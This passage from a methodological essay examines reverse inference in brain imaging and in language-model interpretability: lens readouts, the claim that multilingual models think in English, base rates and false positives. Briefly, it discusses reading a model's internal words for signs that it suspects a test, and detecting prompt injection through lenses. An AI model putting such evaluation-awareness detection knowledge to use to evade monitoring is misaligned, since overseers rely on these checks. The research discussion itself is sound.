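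Classifiers achieve high accuracy partly because they choose from a short list of answers. Poldrack and Yarkoni observe that telling faces from houses is much easier than telling faces from every other class of object. A classifier trained on two categories has to choose one of them even when neither is right, which is another case of the problem of the unconsidered process. The labels are also usually tasks, and recognising a task is easier than identifying the mental operations people use to do it. One study trained classifiers to predict processes, with good accuracy for many of them, but researchers had first annotated each task by hand with the processes they believed it involved.

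Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) raise a different objection, that the brain may not use the information a classifier can decode from it. A car's warm bonnet is good evidence that someone has just driven the car, even though nothing in the car responds to the warmth. A side effect of pain could likewise be good evidence that someone is in pain, but it would be poor evidence that the decoded pattern represents pain for the rest of the brain or contributes to what the person does next. Claims about how a mind works are often claims about how it uses information, and decoding accuracy alone does not support them.

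### Inference to the best explanation

Calzavarini and Cevolani defend reverse inference as a form of inference to the best explanation, which means inferring the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. They divide it into a strong form, which gives a reason to accept the hypothesis, and a weak form, which is used only to select or invent hypotheses worth testing.

The weak form has produced some interesting suggestions. Pauli and colleagues (2016) divided the striatum into five zones and calculated how much more often studies that used each of many psychological terms reported activity in each zone. The posterior caudate was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had mostly attributed to the cortex. Genon and colleagues (2017) found that one part of the premotor cortex was active in tasks as different as remembering, imagining scenes and deceiving people.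 They later speculated that all of these need a common operation, "sequential processing". Each team's inference only had to guide the next experiment better than a guess would have, even if it was not reliable.

The strong form faces an objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. As Dellsén describes it in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, we may have no reason to think that any of the available explanations is true, so the best of them may be only the best of a bad lot. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, answers that the rule should apply only to someone who already has certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. He argues that bad lots then do not arise, but the inference can take place only relatively late in an inquiry. If he is right, the rule offers little help with unfamiliar tasks, for which imaging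 researchers mostly want it.

### The anterior cingulate and pain

All of these issues came up in a dispute over the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that many kinds of task activate. Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011), in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control*, had reported that all three activate an overlapping area there. But Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that activity in the region is reliable evidence of pain but not of the other two.

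They relied on Neurosynth, which by then covered 10,903 studies. Neurosynth extracts words and coordinates from papers automatically, so it can't distinguish increases in activity from decreases, or one meaning of a word from another. For any word and any point in the brain, it compares how often papers with the word report activity at that point with how often papers without the word do. It then calculates the posterior probability of the word given the activity, with the prior set to 0.5, and a Z-score, which measures how surprising the difference would be if the word and the activity were unrelated.

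Lieberman and Eisenberger tested the words "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points along the middle of the dACC. "Pain" passed their threshold for significance at seven of the points, "conflict" at one, and the other two words at none. At each of those seven points, the Z-score for "pain" was also significantly higher than those for the other three words. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the best general account of what the region does.

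The step that failed was the comparison of Z-scores. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, objected that a Z-score measures the strength of the evidence that an association exists, and says little about how strong the association is. The textbook formula for comparing two proportions shows what he meant:

$$Z = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

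Here $p_1$ is the share of the $n_1$ papers with the word that report activity, $p_0$ is the share of the $n_0$ papers without it, and $p$ is the share of all papers together. As $n_1$ grows, the denominator shrinks and Z rises, even if the association stays the same. Take two invented words in a database of 11,000 papers:

| Word | Papers with the word | Active with it | Active without it | Likelihood ratio | Z |
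|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 100 | 12% | 5% | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Activity is better evidence for B, but A has the higher Z-score because more people have studied it. Ranking mental processes by Z-score can therefore put a widely studied process ahead of one for which the activity is better evidence.

Lieberman and Eisenberger chose Z-scores because estimates for rare words are erratic, and Z-scores make some allowance for that. They also pointed out that frequent words did not generally score higher, and that "executive" scored lower than "pain" despite appearing in 531 studies to pain's 410. So the number of papers can't explain the whole result, and pain may well have a stronger link to the dACC than "executive" does. Yarkoni accepts that parts of the dACC respond preferentially in studies of pain. But he argues that a researcher with too little data on a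 rare word should withhold judgement, because a lack of data does not make a Z-score a measure of association.

When he ranked terms by their posteriors instead, "pain" was no longer the top term at most points in the region. At one point, its posterior was 82 per cent, between "experiencing" at 86 and "empathic" at 81. Elsewhere the leading terms included "aversive", "abuse" and "dysregulation". Some of these are probably the erratic rare words that Lieberman and Eisenberger worried about, but such a list hardly supports the claim that the region is selective for pain.

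The 82 per cent figure depends on Neurosynth's artificial prior of 50 per cent, so it is not the probability that someone with activity at that point is in pain. A rise from 50 to 82 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, which is moderate evidence on Jeffreys's scale and twice the ratio Poldrack found for language and Broca's area. If the prior is instead the actual frequency of "pain" in the database, 3.5 per cent, the same ratio gives a posterior of only 14 per cent. In a second reply, Yarkoni reported that with this prior, most of the dACC stays below 10 per cent. The best single guess from activity in the region would be "motor", simply because that word occurs in about 18 per cent of the studies. He doesn't regard these frequencies as correct priors either. He argues that a claim about what a person is probably experiencing requires some prior, whereas Z-scores stay the same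 whatever the prior.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues checked the claim without relying on word counts. They took one of the seven points that had seemed selective for pain, found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240. Only 12 per cent were about pain, while half were about cognition. This calculation is the more persuasive of the two because a person judged what each study was about, but it covers a single point and still depends on which studies people choose to run.

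Lieberman and Eisenberger's choice of rivals was also a problem, because their main comparison left out fear, reward and the control of bodily functions such as heart rate, all of which have well-known links to the dACC. Yarkoni compared this to asking people whether they prefer green, fuchsia, orange or yellow and then announcing that green is the only colour people like. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that by "selective" they had meant only that pain was a more reliable source of activity than the other terms of interest. Yarkoni pointed out that, on that definition, someone who left pain out of their terms of interest could use the same data to show that the region is selective for fear.

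They also replied that fear was never a true alternative to pain, because both belong to a family of distress-related processes. That may be so, but then the region would be selective for distress, and their title's claim about pain would be wrong.

Yarkoni also ran the kind of test Machery's approach requires, comparing pain directly with one rival at a time and using only studies that mentioned one term and not the other. The dACC was active more often in pain studies than in studies of emotion or touch, but not detectably more often than in studies of salience, fear or bodily control. These tests had only a few hundred studies each, so they could have missed a real difference. They are also biased, probably in favour of pain, because a device on the skin reliably causes intense pain, while the pictures researchers use to provoke fear or disgust are usually mild. A region that played the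 same part in pain and in these emotions would still be active more often in the pain studies.

Yarkoni concluded that a researcher who sees dACC activity in a single study can infer "almost nothing" about pain. Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic, because neuroscientists have not settled whether to judge a reverse inference by its posterior or its Bayes factor. The two measures do answer different questions, and a likelihood ratio of 4.6 would be useful to someone who already had good reason to expect pain. But Lieberman and Eisenberger's ranking used neither measure, so their conclusion fails whichever one the field adopts.

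### The ontology problem

The dispute also shows that the ratio depends on how experiments are labelled. Mislabelled experiments may already have lowered Poldrack's ratio for Broca's area, and the effect can be large. Suppose a region responds 60 per cent of the time when a process is present and 10 per cent when it is absent, for a ratio of 6. If a fifth of the experiments labelled "absent" actually involve the process, the measured false-positive rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 per cent, and the ratio falls to 3. Labels that are too broad also distort the ratio. If "memory" covers two processes equally often and only one of them activates the region, the measured ratio does not accurately describe either process.

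Neuroscientists call this the ontology problem. An ontology is an agreed list of the things in a field and the relations between them. Poldrack and Yarkoni contrast their field with molecular biology, where a researcher can identify a protein by its database number and be certain that colleagues mean the same one. Psychology has no comparably firm way to identify mental processes. They found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Researchers who use this phrase assume that a particular task isolates a particular mental process, but others have seriously questioned that assumption for the N-back, one of the most popular of these tasks. In the N-back, people watch a series of items and report when one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Even a hand-labelled database may record only that people did an N-back task with pictures of faces,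 not whether they were rehearsing names, holding images in mind or relying on familiarity.

Price and Friston (2005) proposed to solve the problem with more abstract labels. The area of fusiform gyrus that responds to words, pictures and braille might always be doing "sensorimotor integration", and activity there would then reveal that process with certainty. Klein objects that we would learn very little from this, because nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement at some level of description, and it is hard to think of a theory that the finding could contradict. He gives the analogy of a truck with an engine brake, whose pistons sometimes drive the truck and sometimes slow it down. A description general enough to cover both functions would also apply to everything else under the bonnet.

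Klein would rather test psychological categories against the brain. If two supposedly different tasks engage the same network, perhaps they are one task, and if a category has no distinctive pattern of brain activity, perhaps psychologists should drop it. In the study by Lenartowicz and colleagues, task switching was much harder to distinguish from the other components of cognitive control than they were from each other, and Klein takes this as a reason to consider dropping it. But the same result could arise if task switching is a real process that existing experiments isolate badly. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which experiments made people switch tasks in the relevant sense, and that requires a definition of task switching that doesn't come from the scans.

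## The same argument applied to language models

Claims about how language models reason often follow Poldrack's three steps, with a lens in place of the scanner. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the Dutch opening "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own") and applied the logit lens as the model continued the sentence. The English word "growing" appeared in the readouts several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", a Dutch verb for growing things. They suggest that the model may plan words in advance, in English. Written out in full, the argument is:

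1. The readouts show pattern R. Here, "growing" appears well before "kweken".
2. R reflects the model and not the lens.
3. Process C, here planning a word in advance, produces R.
4. Little else produces R.
5. So the model performed C.

Premise 1 depends on what researchers count as the pattern. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, count any token that could begin an English word, so "f" and "fl" both count towards "flower". They therefore had to drop German, French and Russian words that begin with the same token as their English translations. Averaging can also create a pattern that no single run shows. If each of a hundred runs jumps from one answer to another at a different layer, the average curve across layers will rise gradually.

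Premise 2 is false if the pattern comes from the lens, as it can when a tuned lens outputs the final answer at an early layer. Applying a second lens to the same vectors is an easy way to check for this. But the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end by multiplying by the same unembedding matrix, so they can agree because they share a bias.

Premise 3 is false if the process can occur without the pattern. For example, a plan that no single token names might never appear in a readout. But the pattern can still be evidence for the process when it does appear. If planning produced the pattern only 10 per cent of the time, and the pattern appeared 0.5 per cent of the time without planning, the likelihood ratio would be 20. A low P(R | C) mainly weakens the opposite inference, that a process did not occur because its word is missing from the readout.

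The Dutch example is weakest at premise 4. The second word of the prompt, "telen", also means "to grow", so "growing" could have appeared just because the prompt mentioned growing. A prompt that led to "kweken" without mentioning growing would be a fairer test. Researchers can also measure how often a pattern appears when the process is absent.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, and it depends on the prior, as it does in brain imaging.

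### Decodable content, use and process

"The model performs C" can also cover claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a researcher can decode some content from the model's vectors. A stronger claim is that the model uses this content to produce its output. The strongest is that this use amounts to a particular process, such as deliberating, planning or recalling. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, with supporting examples from neuroscience. In their view, the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from results, despite earlier attempts that include a conceptual framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024).

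Content can be decodable even if the system doesn't use it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Some of these directions clearly distinguished closely related target languages. But when they altered the vector at the last token of the prompt, where they had found the distinction, the model's choice between those languages did not change. To show that a model uses some content, a researcher has to change that content and check that the output changes as predicted.

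Such an experiment still may not identify the process. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches where temporary silencing disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing had upset downstream regions, so its effect did not show what the silenced region itself does. Similarly, when researchers remove a language model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

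Identifying a process requires predictions that rival processes don't share. Suppose a researcher removed "growing" from the early vectors in the Dutch example, and the model then chose a different verb. This would show that the model had used the concept, but not whether it had planned the verb or only kept the topic available and reused it when it needed a verb. If it had planned the verb, the words leading up to "kweken" should also change wherever they depended on which verb was coming, whereas if it had only reused the topic, they should mostly stay the same.

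### Do multilingual models think in English?

Wendler and colleagues quote a news report's claim that a language model "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". They tested the idea on Llama 2, which Meta trained on text that was about 90 per cent English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur" for the model to translate. The model produced the Chinese word for "flower", but the logit lens decoded the English word "flower" from intermediate layers.

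The pattern held across many words. In the largest version of the model, which has 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had a noticeable probability in the first 40. The English word was then more probable until about layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten. The same thing happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

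So English words are decodable from the middle layers of Llama 2, at least with the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) later compared three methods on the same vectors: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model of how vectors cluster when the input is in each language. On exam-style questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question.

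Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true internal language, so their comparison cannot determine which method is right. Two of the methods also gave unsurprising answers, because the tuned lens learns to predict an output that is usually in the language of the question, and the statistical model learned its clusters from the language of the input. Their disagreement with the logit lens therefore doesn't refute Wendler and colleagues, but it does mean that "the model's internal language" depends on how one measures it.

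The preference for English also depends on the model. Bayazit and colleagues found that it was weaker in Aya-23 and Apertus, two models with more multilingual training. Schut and colleagues checked how often the English equivalent of a generated word appeared in the logit-lens readouts. For Mandarin, the share was 71 per cent in Google's Gemma 2 and 41 per cent in a larger version of Aya-23. The English equivalents were mostly of nouns and verbs. We can't tell from these figures how much of the effect is particular to English without the same count for another language, such as German.

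Part of the preference could come from the unembedding matrix. A token's score is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's row of the matrix, $h$ is the normalised vector, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. At the same positive cosine, a token with a longer row gets a higher score. In the largest Llama 2, row lengths average 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the normalised vectors have a length of about 90. Suppose a vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the rows for both an English word and its Chinese translation, but the English row is one standard deviation longer. The English word's score is then higher by 90 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 2.1, and the softmax makes it about eight times as probable as the Chinese word.

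*Language Confusion Gate* (2025), which studies models that switch to the wrong language, reports that tokens from languages with a lot of training data do tend to have longer rows. In one example, dividing each score by the row's length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. But row length accounted for only some of these errors. Repeating Wendler and colleagues' measurement with the same correction would show how much of the English lead row length explains.

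Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that don't belong to any particular language. They found that the vectors in these layers were largely orthogonal to the directions of output tokens, so most of what these vectors contained had no direct effect on any token's score. They conclude that the model's common language is "not English but concepts", although these concepts lie closer to English words because of the training data. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) fits this view. It finds that correct answers often appear in an intermediate layer in a language other than the target, and concludes that the model solves the task in these layers at some level of abstraction.

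Later papers have sometimes dropped the qualification. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues as having "empirically confirm[ed]" that models like Llama 2 reason in English-based spaces. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares a model's internal vectors for the same problems in different languages. Vectors for widely used languages were more similar to the English ones, and the paper takes this to suggest "an English-centered latent reasoning pathway". But similarity is symmetric, and French and English vectors may resemble each other because both are close to a shared representation. The paper would need to show that vectors for other languages resemble the English ones more than they resemble each other.

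### Evidence that the model uses English or shared concepts

Besides decoding layers, Schut and colleagues steered models towards topics by adding vectors computed from example sentences, such as sentences about animals. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the model's representations were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well, so the model must choose the words for these topics in English.

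Another explanation is that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a shared concept because the models handle English best. An experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) makes this more plausible. They used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They averaged Llama 2's vectors for a concept over prompts that named it in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into a prompt that asked for a translation from French to Chinese. The model translated the concept better from the average than from a single prompt's vector. Dumas and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging out noise.

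They reasoned that if each language had its own version of a concept, a mixture of versions should be harder to translate. The result is evidence against that hypothesis, but not against the idea that the model thinks in English, because a model that first converted every word into English would also have a common representation to average.

Qian and Scherrer designed controls that separate language from content more sharply. They found passages that Gemma 3 translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the last token of the good prompt into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a prompt about a different passage. The table shows how much the score against an English reference translation improved when the good prompt asked for English and the bad one asked for another language.

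| Source of the copied vector | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same passage | 8.0 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| Different passage | 7.8 | 28.5 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, a vector from an unrelated passage helped just as much, so the vector supplied a signal to write in English but no detectable content. The content of the passage made a difference only from layer 17. In a reading test with four possible answers, copying a vector from a prompt the model had answered correctly gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Vectors from other questions left accuracy near chance.

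The good prompts in the table asked for English, so the switch at layer 16 could simply reflect that request. Qian and Scherrer consider English the default partly because the choice of a specific non-English language took effect only around layer 24. They found the same order of stages in two other models. If they are right, some of the English in the middle layers is a provisional setting for the output language, and it appears before the content the model is supposedly reasoning about. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* also describes separate processes for maintaining the target language and representing meaning. The order may depend on the task, though. Dumas and colleagues also found that language came before the concept in translation, but they cite a study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues (2025) that found the opposite order.

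These experiments give good evidence that models use shared concepts and a separate signal for the output language. Swapping one concept for another inside a model can provide further evidence that the model uses those concepts. None of the experiments shows that the model thinks in English in the news report's sense, which requires a step that takes an English word as input and translates it.

Words with several meanings could test whether a model translates through English. English uses "spring" for both a season and a metal coil, while French has separate words, "printemps" and "ressort". A model that passed only the English word to its later layers should sometimes translate "ressort" into Chinese as the season. A model that passed on the concept should not make this error, even if the concept lay closest to the English word. Such errors would be strong evidence for translation from English,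 but their absence would be weaker evidence against it, because the vector could carry the English word along with enough context to make its meaning clear.

### Language models compared with brains

Activity in Broca's area was only weak evidence of language processing, mainly because many other tasks activate it too. Even a perfect scanner would not have fixed this. The same problem can therefore arise in language models, although measurement noise is hardly a concern there. A researcher can record every number a model computes, whereas fMRI gives only a coarse picture of a brain, and can repeat a run exactly by using the same input and settings.

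Being able to intervene is a bigger advantage. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) borrows from the study of patients with brain damage. It proposes to infer what artificial damage caused a model's picture-naming errors, then apply that damage to a fresh copy and check that the errors recur, which nobody could do with a patient. The paper goes too far when it groups activation patching with lenses and probes as methods that only identify correlations, since patching changes the computation. Schut and colleagues warn, however, that steering can push a model's vectors outside their usual range, where its behavior may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

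Lens readouts can also contain words, such as "spider", whereas activity in the insula is only a quantity, which Lindstrom needed other studies to connect with love. These words help a great deal with claims about what a model represents. They help less with claims about processes, because they more often correspond to topics than to operations. If the word "plan" appeared in a readout, the most likely explanation would be that the text was about plans.

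In other respects, researchers who study language models are worse off. The labels in Poldrack's database were crude, but psychologists had at least designed tasks they believed engaged particular processes. To do a similar calculation for deliberation in a language model, researchers need some runs in which the model certainly deliberates and others in which it certainly doesn't. Without a definition of deliberation for models, they can't sort the runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include "the ontology question" among the field's open problems.

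Layer depth is not a simple measure of time either. The layers run in order at each token, but the order in which answers appear in a layer curve need not reflect a sequence of thoughts. Suppose layer 30 adds 2 points to the score for answer A, layer 50 adds 3 points to the score for answer B, and each would have added the same amount without the other. The layer curve favours A at first and then switches to B, even though no layer has revised the earlier answer. Adding the points in the opposite order would give the same final scores. To show that the model revised its answer, a researcher would have to remove layer 30's contribution and find that layer 50 then behaved differently. When the model generates text, it also runs through all its layers again for each new token, so an early layer at one token runs after the late layers at the token before it.

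### Borrowing terms from psychology

Terms such as "deliberation", "planning" and "thinking" come from the study of people. The strongest reason to borrow them is that they can bring a theory that makes predictions. Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscientific theory of how information in the brain becomes available for report and reasoning. They began with representations that a model can put into words, then tested whether these had other properties that the theory assigns to a workspace. Borrowing the term also brought in people who knew the theory well. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing during their discussions with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. An invented name for the same representations might have attracted less scrutiny.

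The case against borrowing these terms is that they also suggest properties nobody has tested. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which announces the research to a general audience, opens with the images and plans that readers find in their own conscious minds. A reader could easily come away with the impression that the model has conscious experience, which is a much larger claim than saying it can report and use certain information.

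Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of similar processes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns against assuming that language models write as people do, and notes that a model 1 per cent of the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people do. The borrowed terms were already imprecise. For example, researchers dispute whether the N-back task isolates working memory.

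Researchers can reasonably borrow a term for a human process if they state which of its properties they are attributing to the model. A claim that a model deliberates might mean that it computes support for two answers, that a later step depends on both, and that this step affects which answer it gives. An experiment could find any of these missing. People also associate deliberation with effort and awareness, but attributing those to a model would require separate evidence.

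## Base rates: how often a pattern appears without the process

A researcher who has defined deliberation precisely still needs to know how often the readouts would look the same if the model had not deliberated. Poldrack could estimate this false-positive rate from the BrainMap database. Researchers who use lenses have no such database, so they must calculate or measure how often a pattern arises from ordinary causes, such as the frequency of a word or the number of readouts they examined.

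### Common words and lens bias

Some words rank high in a readout almost regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability the logit lens gave each word across a large sample of text and comparing it with the model's own average. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so for words the model tends to predict, the lens's average probability was typically 16 to 32 times lower than the model's. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

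Belrose and colleagues therefore warn against reading such a layer curve as the model updating its beliefs. A rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, because it would already have moved them. But someone who knew the logit lens's bias could predict at an early layer that the favoured words would, on average, lose probability in later layers.

The tuned lens removes most of this bias, but its early readouts still favour common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used it to track next-word predictions on Wikipedia passages. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of that text and a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions. At the first layer, they were the top prediction more than 75 per cent of the time, and almost 80 per cent of those predictions had changed by the final layer. If each change counted as evidence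 of reconsideration, it would follow that the model reconsiders most of the words it predicts.

With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found the opposite: tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. But there are also tens of thousands of these less common tokens, so a nearly arbitrary choice would usually be one of them. The model can therefore seem to start from common tokens or from rare ones, depending on which lens is used to decode the same vectors.

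Gupta and colleagues rely on the tuned lens to conclude that early layers make "statistical guesses". But a tuned lens is trained to make the best prediction it can from a layer's vectors. If it can extract almost nothing about the next word from an early layer, its best prediction is how common each word is, so "the" always ranks first. Common words would then appear in early readouts whether or not the model had guessed anything.

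They tested for an effect of this kind by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. This counts against the lens just copying the frequencies it was trained on. However, "the" may have stayed high because its row in the unembedding matrix resembles those of other common words, whose weight they had not changed. The test also doesn't show whether the common words come from the model's vectors or from $b_\ell$, the constant that the tuned lens adds for every prompt. Feeding the lens the average vector for each layer would help distinguish the two.

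When the correct answer is a rare word, layer readouts can wrongly suggest that the model first chose a more common word and then corrected itself. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is", and "Sydney" is 20 times as common as "Canberra" in ordinary text. A lens that starts from word frequencies gives "Sydney" a head start of ln 20, or 3.0, in log-odds. Suppose also that each layer shifts the log-odds by 0.2 towards "Canberra".

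| Layer | Head start of "Sydney" | Support for "Canberra" so far | Log-odds of "Canberra" | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | Sydney |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Sydney |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | Canberra |
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 | Canberra |

The readout switches from the popular wrong answer to the right one at layer 15, even though no layer added support for "Sydney". A study that includes only questions that have a rare correct answer and that the model gets right could find this switch nearly every time. Researchers can measure how much the readout favours "Sydney" in similar sentences about other countries and subtract that amount. If "Sydney" still led, something about the prompt must have favoured it, which would be a more interesting finding.

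Earlier layers can also favor one of a fixed set of answers by default. Gupta and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B label reviews "positive" or "negative", and on average "positive" led until the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. They describe the later layers as reasoning between the options. But if "positive" leads for most reviews, its early lead on a negative review is not evidence that the model first misjudged that review.

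Their best evidence about these layers comes from copying vectors from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question, which doesn't require a lens. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The kind of answer therefore seems to become fixed partway through the network. The experiment doesn't show how the model then chooses between the letters, or whether that choice involves reasoning.

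### Searching many layers and positions

A researcher who inspects 25 layers at 100 positions, and reads the top 10 words each time, sees 25,000 words. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words and each is equally likely to appear in any place. One given word should then turn up 25,000/100,000 = 0.25 times, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{100{,}000}\right)^{2{,}500} \approx 1 - e^{-0.25} \approx 22\%$$

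Researchers usually look for more than one word. Someone looking for signs that a model suspects a test might accept "fake", "staged", "fictional", "exam" and many others. If any of 20 words counts, the expected number of hits is 5, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent.

This severely limits the likelihood ratio. P(R | C) can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate. The table shows this maximum for four searches over the same 25 layers.

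| What counts as a hit | Expected chance hits | Chance of at least one | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at one position | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 400 |
| Any of 20 words at one position | 0.05 | 4.9% | 20 |
| One word at any position | 0.25 | 22% | 4.5 |
| Any of 20 words at any position | 5 | 99.3% | 1.01 |

The same word in a readout can be very strong evidence or almost none, depending on which other words the researcher would have accepted. This matters for exploratory tools such as the one Gurnee and colleagues used, which shows the top word for every layer and position and lets the user pin words to follow them through the grid. In one example, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readouts while Sonnet 4.5 counted to five. Finding "halfway" at the middle of the count is much stronger evidence if the reader predicted it than if they noticed it while browsing,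 because many other words would have seemed just as apt to someone browsing.

Searches on this scale occur in practice. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts 50 words about falsity, 15 English and 35 Chinese, in the Jacobian-lens readouts of Qwen3-8B. It checks the top ten words at every generated token in each of the 25 layers from 8 to 32. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so a response of 100 tokens should contain about eight hits even if the readouts were random. A single "wrong" or "bogus" would therefore be meaningless. But the paper averages the counts over whole responses and many facts, and uses the same lens for every model. A difference between two models is much more informative than the presence of a hit, because chance should produce a similar number of hits in both.

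Real readouts aren't uniform, however. The topic of a text brings up related words, so when a response is about whether a claim is true, "false" may well appear in the readout even if the model believes the claim. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that if English words have longer rows in the unembedding matrix, their scores will vary more, and a list of only the highest scores will favour them. If the scores of irrelevant words are normally distributed around zero, a word whose row is 15 per cent longer than average (about one standard deviation in the largest Llama 2) will reach the top 10 of 100,000 about six times as often as an average word.

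The readouts are also not independent. Each layer adds to a running vector, so a word that ranks high at one layer will often rank high at the next. If chance hits always came in runs of ten neighbouring layers, the expected number of hits for one word would still be 0.25, but the expected number of runs would be only 0.025. The chance of seeing the word at all would therefore fall from 22 to about 2.5 per cent. When the word did appear, it would rank high at ten layers in a row, which would look like a robust finding but amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

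These departures can make the uniform calculation too pessimistic or too optimistic, so researchers have to measure the chance rate on prompts where the process is absent. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in AI-assisted science, argues that a negative control has to go through the whole analysis, including the rules for selecting results. Suppose a method picks the right one of 100 options 90 per cent of the time. If it also picks that option 1 per cent of the time when there is nothing to find, the likelihood ratio is 90. If a leak in the procedure raises that 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the ratio falls to 9, as if there were only ten options.

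For a lens, the selection rule may be a person's judgement. The review of the Jacobian lens suggests giving a language model the top ten words from every layer and position, and says this would probably have been enough to reveal one case of prompt injection. That may be right, but a language model can find a theme in almost any 25,000 words. A control would be to also give it readouts from ordinary prompts, without saying which are which, and count how often it reports something suspicious in the ordinary ones.

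### Networks with nothing to find

Another way to estimate a false-positive rate is to apply a method to a system that can't contain the process. In a famous 2009 brain-imaging study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found points in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests.

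*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The paper runs 300 film reviews through the model, finds the main directions of variation in each layer's vectors, and tests whether each direction correlates with whether a review is positive or negative. Many of the correlations pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Correcting for the number of tests should remove them, as it would have for the salmon.

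Probes are a harder case, because they can perform well on a random network for a good reason. The words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment, and random layers scramble them without destroying all of this information. A probe can learn to unscramble it. To find out what training adds, the paper trains the same probe on 100 random networks and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

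With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The choice of comparison changed the results considerably:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
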